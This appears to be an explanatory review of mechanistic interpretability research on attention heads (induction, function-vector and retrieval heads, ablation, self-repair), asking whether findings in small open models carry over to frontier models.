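# Do findings about attention heads in small open models hold for frontier language models?

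## Attention heads, and what it means for a finding to transfer

An attention head is a component of the transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current large language models. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words, punctuation) and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Attention heads move information between tokens, while most other parts of the model process each token separately. A model with a few billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) can have a thousand attention heads.

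Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside such networks, have found heads that seem to have specific jobs. For instance, induction heads continue a repeated pattern, and retrieval heads copy a requested fact out of a long document. Most of this work used open models of 13 billion parameters or fewer, while the most capable models are newer and mostly closed to outsiders. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that if heads and the circuits they form recur across models, lessons from toy models could apply to models that nobody has examined. Otherwise, each model and each task needs a large effort of its own.

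### What a head computes

A transformer keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token. It looks up the initial vector from the token's identity, then passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, made of several heads, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network that works on one token's vector at a time. Both parts add their output to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into one score for each entry in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities.

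Inside a head, three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. For the current token i, the head computes

$$a_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(h_i W_Q)\,(h_{\le i} W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)(h_{\le i} W_V)$$

where h_i is the vector of token i, h_≤i stacks the vectors of that token and all earlier ones, and d_k is the length of a key. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and sum to one. A fourth matrix, W_O, brings the result back to the width of the residual stream, and the model adds it there.

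Suppose a model has read the five tokens "Yesterday the dog hurt its" and is about to predict the sixth. In this example, with invented scores, the query at "its" has a scaled score of 4 against "dog", 2 against "hurt" and 0 against each of the other three tokens. Exponentiating the scores gives 54.6, 7.4 and three 1s, which sum to about 65. The head therefore puts 84% of its attention on "dog", 11% on "hurt" and about 1.5% on each remaining token. It adds its output, which is mostly the value vector of "dog", to the residual stream at "its", where later layers can use it to raise the logit of "paw".

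The four matrices act only in pairs. W_Q and W_K together determine where the head attends, and Elhage and colleagues call them the QK (query-key) circuit. W_V and W_O together determine what the head copies from there and how that changes the output, and they are called the OV (output-value) circuit. In the example, the QK circuit produces the 84% on "dog". An attention map shows that percentage, but not whether the head copies the word itself, the fact that the noun is singular, or the fact that it names an animal.

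The split between QK and OV circuits also produces odd errors, which are a good check that the split is real. Elhage and colleagues note that if one head in a one-layer model raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This happens because the QK circuit links "keep" to "in" and "at", the OV circuit links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", and neither handles all three words at once. OV circuits can also be inspected directly. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in one of their models were copying, meaning that attention to a token raised that token's probability, though they describe the summary statistic behind this count as imperfect.

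All of this came from models with one or two layers and no MLPs, while GPT-3 has 96 layers. From the second layer on, a head's queries and keys depend on what earlier heads wrote to the residual stream, so a description of one head may be incomplete unless it covers others.

### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers test whether a head matters by ablating it (switching it off) while the model runs and measuring how the model's output changes. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros, mean ablation with its average over many prompts, and resample ablation with its output on another prompt. Later layers may never have received a vector of zeros in training, so zero ablation can make the model's output worse for reasons that have little to do with the head's job. Mean ablation carries a milder form of the same risk. Rai and colleagues repeat an illustration in which a component's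 outputs all lie on a circle, so their mean falls at the centre, where no real output lies.

A large drop in performance after ablating a head is evidence that the model relied on that head for the behaviour on the prompts tested, but it does not show what the head contributed.

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on "The capital city of France is", which leads to "Paris", and on "The capital city of Italy is", which leads to "Rome", and saves the activity of every component in both runs. The researcher then repeats the Italian run with one head's output replaced by its output from the French run. If the logit of "Paris" rises relative to "Rome", the head carries information that is to some degree sufficient to restore the answer "Paris". Patching the head's Italian output into the French run tests whether the head was necessary for that answer, and amounts to a resample ablation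 with a carefully chosen replacement.

Patching can find only heads whose output differs between the two prompts. A head that detects only that the answer should be a capital does the same thing in both runs, so swapping its output changes nothing, though zero ablation might show that the model depends on it. Computation is a further limit in large models, since a full search needs a separate run for each component. Rai and colleagues describe an approximation that scores all components with two forward passes and one backward pass. All these methods require access to the model's internal activity, which ordinary users of commercial models do not have.

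### How self-repair hides a head's importance

A component may matter even if ablating it causes only a small drop, because other components may make up for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete played. They removed one whole attention layer at a time and compared how much the layer directly added to the logit of the model's top answer with how far that logit fell without it. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though ablation also deprives later layers of input. The compensation was partial. In the worked examples, a later attention layer, layer 20, contributed more after the ablation, and late MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's logit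 lowered it less.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same thing for single heads on ordinary training text, in several model families. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3. Measuring the head's direct effect by ablation alone would then understate it by more than half.

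The amount of self-repair varied widely from token to token, and sometimes it exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head. Possibly 30% of the repair came from a step that rescales the residual stream before the final prediction. Removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream vector, and the rescaling then magnifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

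Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. On their account nothing switches on after an ablation. Some components already oppose the signal in the intact model, and when the signal weakens, so does their opposition. They tested this by turning a signal down in steps. With λ = 1 for the intact signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for its opposite, they fitted the contribution of each downstream component r as a straight line:

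$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A component with a negative slope γ_r is a "counterweight". In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different families, 68 of 81 components had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the values at settings in between fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model).

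The task was narrow, judging simple statements true or false, and the components were those whose weights point at words for truth or falsity. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the effect, compared with the 30% that Rushing and Nanda suggest for general text, so the two studies may be measuring somewhat different things. The size of a component's slope correlated with a quantity that the researchers computed from the weights alone. If the account held up more widely, someone with the weights of a new model could use this quantity to guess where repair will be strong before ablating anything.

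### Five ways for two heads to correspond

The claim that a head "also exists" in another model can mean several things. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five axes along which a finding might generalise.

| Axis | What two models share | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components that satisfy the same functional criteria, wherever they sit | Both models have heads that do X |
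| Developmental | The point in training at which the components appear | Heads that do X emerge after 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | Absolute or relative position in the stack of layers | Heads that do X sit halfway up |
| Relational | The way the components interact with others | Heads that do X directly follow heads that do Y |
| Configurational | A region or structure in the space of weights | Heads that do X occupy the same region of that space |

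Trott thinks the functional axis is probably the only one on which two circuits must match to count as the same, and that matches on the other axes add confidence. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect "layer 3, head 1" to do the same job in two models, even if they differ only in the random seed used for training.

He tested two of the axes on heads that attend to the previous token, which is about the simplest case available. He used models from Pythia, a family of open models built for research, in four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) with nine random seeds each. At 16 points in training, he fed every model sentences from ten English stories and measured the average share of attention that each head gave to the previous token.

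In all four sizes, these heads emerged at around 1,000 training steps, after roughly 2 billion of some 300 billion tokens. A single curve with the training step as its only input fitted all the models with an R² of 0.95. Trajectories correlated at 0.99 on average between two seeds of the same size, and at 0.95 between two different sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached a higher peak.

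The heads' position was much less consistent than the timing of their formation, so it transferred less well even between near-identical models. In the 14-million-parameter model, the heads appeared in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and across model sizes they tended only weakly towards the middle layers.

Trott acknowledges that this was an easy test. The models share an architecture and training data, and the largest is tiny by current standards. He also measured only where the heads attend, which is the query-key (QK) half of what they do. He did not test whether they copy the same information or matter equally to the output, so we still don't know whether their function transfers, even between these similar models.

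### Whether the same intervention has the same effect

The five axes do not quite cover one practical sense of transfer, which is whether the same intervention on the corresponding heads changes the output by the same amount. Heads in two models can meet the same functional definition and still fail this test, because the effect of an ablation also depends on how the rest of the network responds.

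Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, show this in six Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Their prompts have the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to …", where the model should answer "Mary". They used the same score and threshold in every model to identify the heads that retrieve the name. They estimated the effect of ablating enough of these heads to remove 0.5 logits of direct support for "Mary" over "John".

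In the smallest model, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than the ablation had removed. In the largest model, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits removed was not restored.

Much of the difference comes from copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of whatever token the model is about to predict. When the retrieving heads stop contributing, there is less to suppress, so the suppression weakens and the answer regains some of its lead. In the intact 410-million-parameter model, the copy-suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits, a quarter of the answer's lead. At 12 billion parameters they subtract 0.2, about 5%, so weaker suppression can restore little. This fits the counterweight account of Ahmad and colleagues well. The other attention heads also compensate less in larger models. In a second comparison, with about 0.8 logits removed, they offset about 80% of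 the remaining loss in the smallest model and 9% in the largest, with most of the decline between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters.

If that pattern held generally, ablation in small models would understate what the same heads contribute in large ones. The evidence is mixed. Gupta and colleagues report the same trend in OPT, a second model family. But *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) ablated heads that help a model distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word, and found the opposite trend. Performance fell clearly in Pythia-14M but only slightly in Pythia-410M, where the best-performing layer showed no reliable effect. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated induction heads and describes GPT-2-medium and GPT-2-large, the larger models in its comparison, as the extreme cases of compensation.

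These results may conflict less than they appear to. GPT-2-large has fewer than a billion parameters, a range where Gupta and colleagues also find strong repair, and the studies use different tasks and types of ablation. Redundancy may grow with size among very small models and repair may weaken in larger ones, or the pattern may differ by behaviour. Either way, the effect of an ablation at one model size is a poor guide to its effect at another.

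### Frontier models that outsiders can open

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability at a given time, so the list changes every few months. In early October 2026 it includes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Outsiders with access can send these models prompts but cannot ablate a head or read an attention pattern.

In May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were a matter of months behind the frontier. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in late September on a general capability index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (*Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, 2026). Xiaomi reports a score of 46.3 on the same index for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of the open-weight GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source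 AI model family*, 2026).

Many tests of transfer are therefore possible without a laboratory's help. A researcher who has the weights can check what a head does, where it sits and what it connects to, and can run the ablations. The developmental axis is harder to test because it requires snapshots from the middle of training, and Trott notes that most models come without them. Researchers have tested far less than they could. The largest model named in any experiment above has 12 billion parameters. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it may widen as models grow.

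For closed commercial models, the evidence has to come from the companies. Several of the findings on such models come from Anthropic's research on its own Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was released in October 2024 and whose parameter count has not been published. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) calls it both Anthropic's "lightweight production model" and a frontier model. By October 2026 it is two years old and several generations behind. A mechanism found in it exists in at least one model that the public used, which no study of Pythia can establish, but the finding is not evidence about the largest models of 2024, let alone those of 2026.

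To get those findings, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's MLPs with a more readable substitute made of 30 million features, which are directions in the model's activity that often stand for a recognisable concept. They then traced how these features influence one another on a given prompt. Because they took the attention patterns from the original model as given, their diagrams can show information passing from one token to another but not why any head attended where it did. They also report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

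## Induction heads, from two-layer models to Claude 3.5 Haiku

When a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" comes up again, "Dursley" is a good guess for the next word. Induction heads let a language model make that guess. Elhage and colleagues first described them in 2021 in two-layer models, and researchers at Anthropic have since found them in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

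Call the sequence A B … A, where A is "Mrs" and B is "Dursley" (treated here as one token). The model has reached the second A and should predict B. This takes two heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at B attends to the token just before it, which is A. The head adds to B's vector the information that the preceding token was A.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second A produces a query that matches any key carrying "the preceding token was A". The head therefore attends to B, and its OV circuit raises the logit of B.

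The second step needs the first because the word "Dursley" alone doesn't indicate that it once followed "Mrs", so an ordinary transformer with a single layer cannot form induction heads. The procedure also works for any A and B, including sequences that never occurred in training.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned this last property into a test. They gave a model the same random string of tokens twice in a row and looked for heads that, during the repeat, attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time (prefix matching) and raised that token's logit (copying).

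In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues saw a few heads that met the first condition but not the second. These heads attended to B but lowered its logit, much like the copy-suppression heads that Gupta and colleagues studied in Pythia.

Two models can also pass the test with different circuits. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second route to the same behaviour, in which an earlier head copies the position of the first A to the second A, and the induction head then attends to the token right after the first A.

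### The 2022 case that induction heads drive in-context learning

In-context learning means a model gets better at its task as it reads more of the prompt, though its parameters stay the same. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might produce most of it, even in large models. They measured in-context learning on ordinary text as the difference between the model's loss at the 50th token and at the 500th. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so lower is better.

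"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examined 34 models. Some were attention-only models with one to six layers, and others had the same depths but included MLPs. A third series was Anthropic's general-purpose models, which ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The rest had a modified architecture.

In models with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The gap between the loss on the 50th token and the lower loss on the 500th grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, and induction heads formed during the same period. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. The one-layer model developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

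The modified models were used to test whether induction heads and in-context learning were connected. Each head could blend a token's key with the key of the token before it, which replaces the previous-token head and removes the need for an extra layer. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

Ablation gave the strongest evidence. In the small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for the series that ran up to 13 billion parameters. For those models they relied mainly on the coincidence in timing, with about 15 snapshots per training run where the small models had 200. They rated their own evidence accordingly:

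| Models | Induction heads produce some in-context learning | Induction heads produce most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLPs | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

They also named the most serious rival explanation, which is that a model may learn in that window to combine heads across layers in general, and induction heads may be only one result. A large model has many more heads available for other combinations, so induction heads could account for a smaller share of its in-context learning.

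*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) added causal evidence on how training data affects induction heads. It estimated which training samples did most to form these heads in four Pythia models of 14 million to 160 million parameters. Many of these samples were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX and XML code. Retraining the models without the most influential samples (at most 10% of the total) made the heads form later or more weakly, and repeating those samples made them form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random samples had no such effect.

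In-context learning, again measured by loss, rose and fell with the induction heads. But the models are tiny, and repetitive text could also teach a model other ways of using context. Chen and colleagues accept that a hidden factor could have caused both changes.

*Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) found induction heads in OPT-66B, an open model with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 heads. Only a small share of the heads scored highly on both prefix matching and copying. The researchers also estimated each head's importance for 14 language tasks from how sensitive the model's loss was to that head. They could remove about 70% of the heads, starting with the least important, before average accuracy changed much.

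The induction heads overlapped with the important ones, which Bansal and colleagues took as support for the 2022 hypothesis. Their result shows that heads meeting the definition exist in a model five times as large as any that Olsson and colleagues examined. But the overlap is another correlation, and later work suggests a different reason for it.

### Function-vector heads and few-shot learning

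Most researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, which is more specific than a falling loss. The model is given a few worked examples of a task and then does the task on a new input. For example, given "hot → cold, tall → short, big →", it should answer "small". An induction head that copies literally cannot produce this answer, because "small" is not in the prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output stands for the task itself, here something like "give the opposite". To find them, the researchers averaged each head's output over many correct prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output with its average. The head's score is the resulting gain for the right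 answer:

$$S_{FV} = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

where p̃ is the shuffled prompt, ā is the head's average output, and f(·)[y] is the model's output for the right answer y. This is activation patching with an average as the replacement. For induction heads they used only the attention pattern on repeated random tokens, so their induction score does not check whether a head copies.

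The study tested seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four GPT-2 models with 117 million to 1.6 billion, and Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion. In each model, it compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven of the twelve models, no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15%. The two scores were still correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

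That correlation can distort the results of an ablation study. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the top induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they ablated random heads, but less than when they ablated function-vector heads. They then repeated the ablations, sparing heads in the top 2% of the other kind. In models above a billion parameters, ablating induction heads now lowered accuracy only about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads still lowered it badly, and the gap between the two kinds widened with model size. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

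This may also explain the overlap in OPT-66B. Bansal and colleagues did not separate out function-vector heads, so some of the induction heads they found important may have mattered because they also carried information about the task.

The older, loss-based measure gave the opposite result. In models above 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads did more damage than ablating function-vector heads, though the difference shrank as models grew. So the 2022 and 2025 findings can both be correct.

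*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) helps explain why the two measures give different results. The experiments used models that gain layers during training or run some layers more than once, and measured the loss at each position in a context of 4,096 tokens. When 9% of heads were ablated, removing function-vector heads raised the loss more early in the text, but this increase then largely levelled off. The increase from removing induction heads kept growing and eventually became the larger of the two. Comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th cancels out any increase that is equal at both positions, so this measure reflects the effect of induction heads but mostly excludes that of function-vector heads.

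In the same experiments, these unusual models relied on induction heads more than an ordinary model did, so the balance between the two kinds of head depends on architecture as well as size.

Many function-vector heads also seem to develop from induction heads. In Pythia, induction heads appear at around training step 1,000 of 143,000, about when Trott saw previous-token heads emerge, while function-vector heads appear at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads start out with high induction scores, which decline as their function-vector scores rise. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They suspect that induction is a stepping stone to the more abstract function-vector mechanism. These heads may instead do both jobs, with their attention on repeated tokens merely becoming diluted, but Yin and Steinhardt find that harder to reconcile with the damage from ablating function-vector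 heads that have low induction scores.

If the trend continues beyond 7 billion parameters, literal induction heads would contribute very little to few-shot learning in a frontier model. They could still matter a lot in long documents that repeat names and phrases often.

### Writing an attention score as a sum of feature pairs

Neither these ablations nor the diagrams that Lindsey and colleagues drew for Claude 3.5 Haiku show why a head attends to one token and not another. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explained this with a method called QK attribution.

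The method starts from the fact that the score between two tokens, before the softmax, is a product of their two vectors with a fixed matrix in between. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activity as a few active features at a time, splits each vector into features. If the querying token has features u_i with strengths a_i, and the attended token has features v_j with strengths b_j, then

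$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i\, b_j\,\left(u_i W_Q W_K^{\top} v_j^{\top}\right) + \text{remaining terms}$$

The remaining terms involve a constant bias and whatever the autoencoder did not capture. With these terms included, the sum equals the score exactly, and a researcher can list the feature pairs by size.

The earlier example had a score of 4 between "its" and "dog". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "its" has the feature "belongs to something" with strength 2, and "dog" has the features "singular noun" with strength 3 and "animal" with strength 2. If the matrix, with the scaling included, gives a weight of 0.5 to the pair "belongs to something" and "singular noun", and 0.25 to the pair "belongs to something" and "animal", the pairs contribute 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 and 2 × 2 × 0.25 = 1. Three quarters of the score comes from "dog" being a singular noun.

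Kamath and colleagues also compute how much each head contributes to one feature's influence on another, to find which heads are worth examining on a given prompt.

The method can miss effects of the softmax, which makes the attention a token receives depend on other tokens' scores as well as its own. For example, a head may attend to "dog" mainly because another feature pair lowered the score of "hurt". The method produces the negative terms for every token, but a person still has to go through them by hand. The method also needs changes for models that include a token's position in the query-key calculation, as many current models do.

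### The "Aunt Sally" prompt

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Here A is "Aunt" and B is "Sally". Kamath and colleagues found both steps of the induction mechanism in this example.

In the first step, a small group of heads attends from the first "Sally" to the "Aunt" just before it and writes features meaning that the previous token was "Aunt". A textbook previous-token head attends by position alone, but in Haiku the attention scores came mostly from content. "First name" features on "Sally" matched features on "Aunt" that represent a title before a name and also respond to words like "Mr." Position probably matters as well, for instance when a text contains several titled names, but the researchers left it out of this analysis.

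In the second step, heads at the second "Aunt" attend to "Sally". Two kinds of match seem to combine here, one for any name and one for names of aunts and uncles. The OV circuits then turn "Sally" features into features for saying "Sally".

To test this account, the researchers picked the heads that contributed most to the second step, roughly 3–10% of all heads. In those heads, they turned down the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only in the keys. This did not change the value vectors, so the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts instead, which suggests that the intervention removed the link to this particular aunt without disrupting much else.

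Anthropic has not published how many heads Haiku has. In a model with 1,024 heads, such as Pythia-6.9B, 3–10% would be about 30 to 100 heads, which is a lot for repeating one name. Kamath and colleagues suspect self-repair, in which heads in later layers compensate for the intervention. When they repeated the intervention with the attention patterns of all other heads frozen, they got the same effect with fewer than half as many heads. So some of the 3–10% are heads that they had to steer only to keep them from compensating. They left closer study of this for later.

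In a second prompt, the heads used several matches at once. With "Aunt Mary Sue" in the first sentence and "Aunt Mary" at the end, Haiku continues with "Sue". "Mary" features in the query matched "token after 'Mary'" features in the key, which is the mechanism described in 2021. Separately, "name of aunt or uncle" features matched each other. Cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", contributed little. The heads also had a general bias towards names, whatever the query was. Kamath and colleagues call even this fuller account a dramatic oversimplification.

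### Matching on rhyme, kinship and meaning

Olsson and colleagues had already suspected that induction heads in large models do more than match identical tokens. One head in their 13-billion-parameter model passed the test on random tokens, and when the model read a German sentence, the head also attended to the words that should come next in the English and French versions. Another head handled lists with lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. Olsson and colleagues hypothesised that such heads match and copy abstract features, but they could not analyse the heads' mechanisms to check.

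In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) applied QK attribution to Claude 3.5 Haiku on text from a broad dataset. They found that induction heads in early layers often match literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely. One of the looser heads responds to rhyme. In a poem where one line ends in "dream" and a later one in "gleam", this head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Literal induction cannot explain this attention, because "gleam" has not occurred before.

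In the attribution, a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line matched a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. As in any induction head, the OV circuit then took "the current token is a line break" and wrote "say a line break". The head therefore helps predict that the line ends after "gleam", but does not supply the rhyming word. Luger and colleagues conclude that the looseness is entirely in the QK circuit. They found other heads that match words across languages, antonyms, the first items of two lists, and kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle".

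The usual induction score counts only repeats of identical tokens, so it does not track this behaviour. A survey that relied on this score could therefore miss much of a large model's induction. Luger and colleagues describe what these heads attend to and what they write, but do not report ablating them, so it is unclear how much Haiku depends on them.

Researchers have ablated similar heads in smaller open models. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Pythia, each with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They separated heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words, which they call concept induction heads. When Llama 2 is about to repeat "windowpane", which its tokenizer splits into "window", "p" and "ane", the token-copying heads attend to "window". The concept induction heads attend to "ane", where information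 about the whole word collects.

Feucht and colleagues asked the models to continue lists of words with their translations, synonyms or antonyms, or to copy them. In Llama 2, ablating the concept heads impaired translation, synonyms and antonyms but not the copying of nonsense tokens. Ablating the token heads stopped the model from copying nonsense tokens but left the other tasks largely intact. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, since either kind of head can copy them. With 32 token heads ablated, Llama 2 paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated word for word. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 behaved similarly, but the token-head results for Pythia were less clear.

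These concept heads complicate the conclusion from Haiku. Feucht and colleagues found that the heads write language-independent representations of a word's meaning, so their copying is abstract too. The translation head in the 13-billion-parameter model of 2022 also suggests abstract copying. It scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying, probably because later layers still had to turn its output into a word. A head that matches words across languages may work differently from the rhyme head in Haiku, which copies a line break literally.

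### Which parts of the 2022 account hold in Haiku

Haiku has both the two-step structure and the copying. The evidence for the second step is stronger, because Kamath and colleagues intervened on that step and the repetition stopped. Only attribution supports the first step, and all the evidence comes from a few short prompts.

Exact token matching now looks like a special case of feature matching. A head that compares features will match identical tokens when the features stand for particular words, and rhymes or relatives when they stand for sounds or family roles. Olsson and colleagues offered this as a guess. The results from Haiku confirm their broader hypothesis, but also show that their definition of induction heads was too narrow to include all the heads the hypothesis covers.

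Even in small models, induction probably depends on more than a handful of heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* used the weights alone to sort heads into groups that are well placed to pass information to one another. In one model, a single group contained all five known induction heads along with many others, and ablating the whole group removed 94.7% of the model's in-context copying. In six models from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, deleting two dimensions of the residual stream removed 82–96% of induction. In a new model, looking for the channel that the heads share may therefore be more useful than looking for a list of heads.

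The 2022 claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning in large models has not been tested in Haiku. For few-shot learning, evidence from open models with up to 7 billion parameters is against it, at least for heads that match identical tokens. Nobody has yet measured how much of Haiku's few-shot learning depends on heads that match similar tokens.

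## Retrieval heads and the models they were found in

Induction heads depend on repetition. But a model asked when a long contract expires has to find the date and copy it into its answer, even if the question repeats no phrase from the contract. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced this ability to a small set of attention heads, which they called retrieval heads. They found such heads in every model they examined and described them as universal. Other researchers have since looked for them in models of up to 70 billion parameters, though often with a different score or a different definition of retrieval.

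### The needle test and the retrieval score

Wu and colleagues used the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which they hid one sentence, the needle, in a long text about something else and asked a question that could be answered only from the needle. For example, one needle was a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco, which it gave as eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. They checked by hand that the models could not answer from memory, so a model that recites the needle must have gotten it from the text.

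While the model writes its answer, the researchers note which input token each head attends to most. By their definition, a head copies a token if that input token lies in the needle and is identical to the token the model is generating. The retrieval score of a head h is the share of the needle that it copies:

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

where k is the set of tokens in the needle and g_h is the set of tokens that the head copied.

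In an invented example, the needle is "Maria keeps her spare house key under a blue flowerpot", and each of its ten words is one token. As the model recites the sentence, one head attends most to the matching word in the needle for every word except "a", when it attends most to the first token of the prompt, so it scores 0.9. A second head attends most to the matching word only for "blue" and "flowerpot", so it scores 0.2. A third attends to the needle throughout, but always to the word before the one the model is writing, so it scores 0 even though it may be doing something useful.

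The score also ignores everything except the most attended token. If a head puts 45% of its attention on the start of the prompt and 40% on the right word, that word doesn't count toward its score. Like the induction score that Yin and Steinhardt used, this score measures only the QK half of a head, so the claim that the head copies the word is an inference from the match between what it attends to and what the model writes.

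Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests on each model, combining three needles, each with its own question and haystack, with 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens and ten positions for the needle in the text. They averaged each head's score over these tests and counted a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1.

### Eleven models from four families

The models came from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, all of them open:

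| Family | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7B, and long-context versions of 7B and 13B |
| Mistral | 7B-v0.2, its instruction-tuned version, and Mixtral 8x7B |
| Yi | 6B, and long-context versions of 6B and 34B |
| Qwen1.5 | 14B and its chat version |

The largest of the eleven models were Yi-34B and Mixtral 8x7B. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its MLPs. Several of the eleven are further-trained versions of others on the list. If Mixtral was built from Mistral 7B, as Wu and colleagues presume, the eleven models come from six separate pretraining runs.

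In all of the models, about 3–6% of heads passed the threshold to count as retrieval heads, so a model with 1,024 heads would have roughly 30 to 60 of them. Between 45% and 73% of heads scored exactly zero.

The share of attention heads that are retrieval heads may depend on how wide the heads are. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) compared models of 0.6 billion parameters whose heads differed in width. The models with wider heads had fewer heads in total but about as many retrieval heads, so the share was higher. A model may need a certain number of retrieval heads rather than a certain percentage.

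Wu and colleagues also compared the models' score maps, which list each head's score by layer and number. The maps of a base model and the models derived from it had a correlation above 0.8. Extending the context, tuning the model for chat or converting it into a mixture of experts left the retrieval heads mostly in place. They concluded that these heads form during the original pretraining, even when it uses short texts. The 0.6-billion-parameter models fit this conclusion. In those with the narrowest heads the comparison describes, continued pretraining raised the average number of retrieval heads from four to seven, and all the original ones remained.

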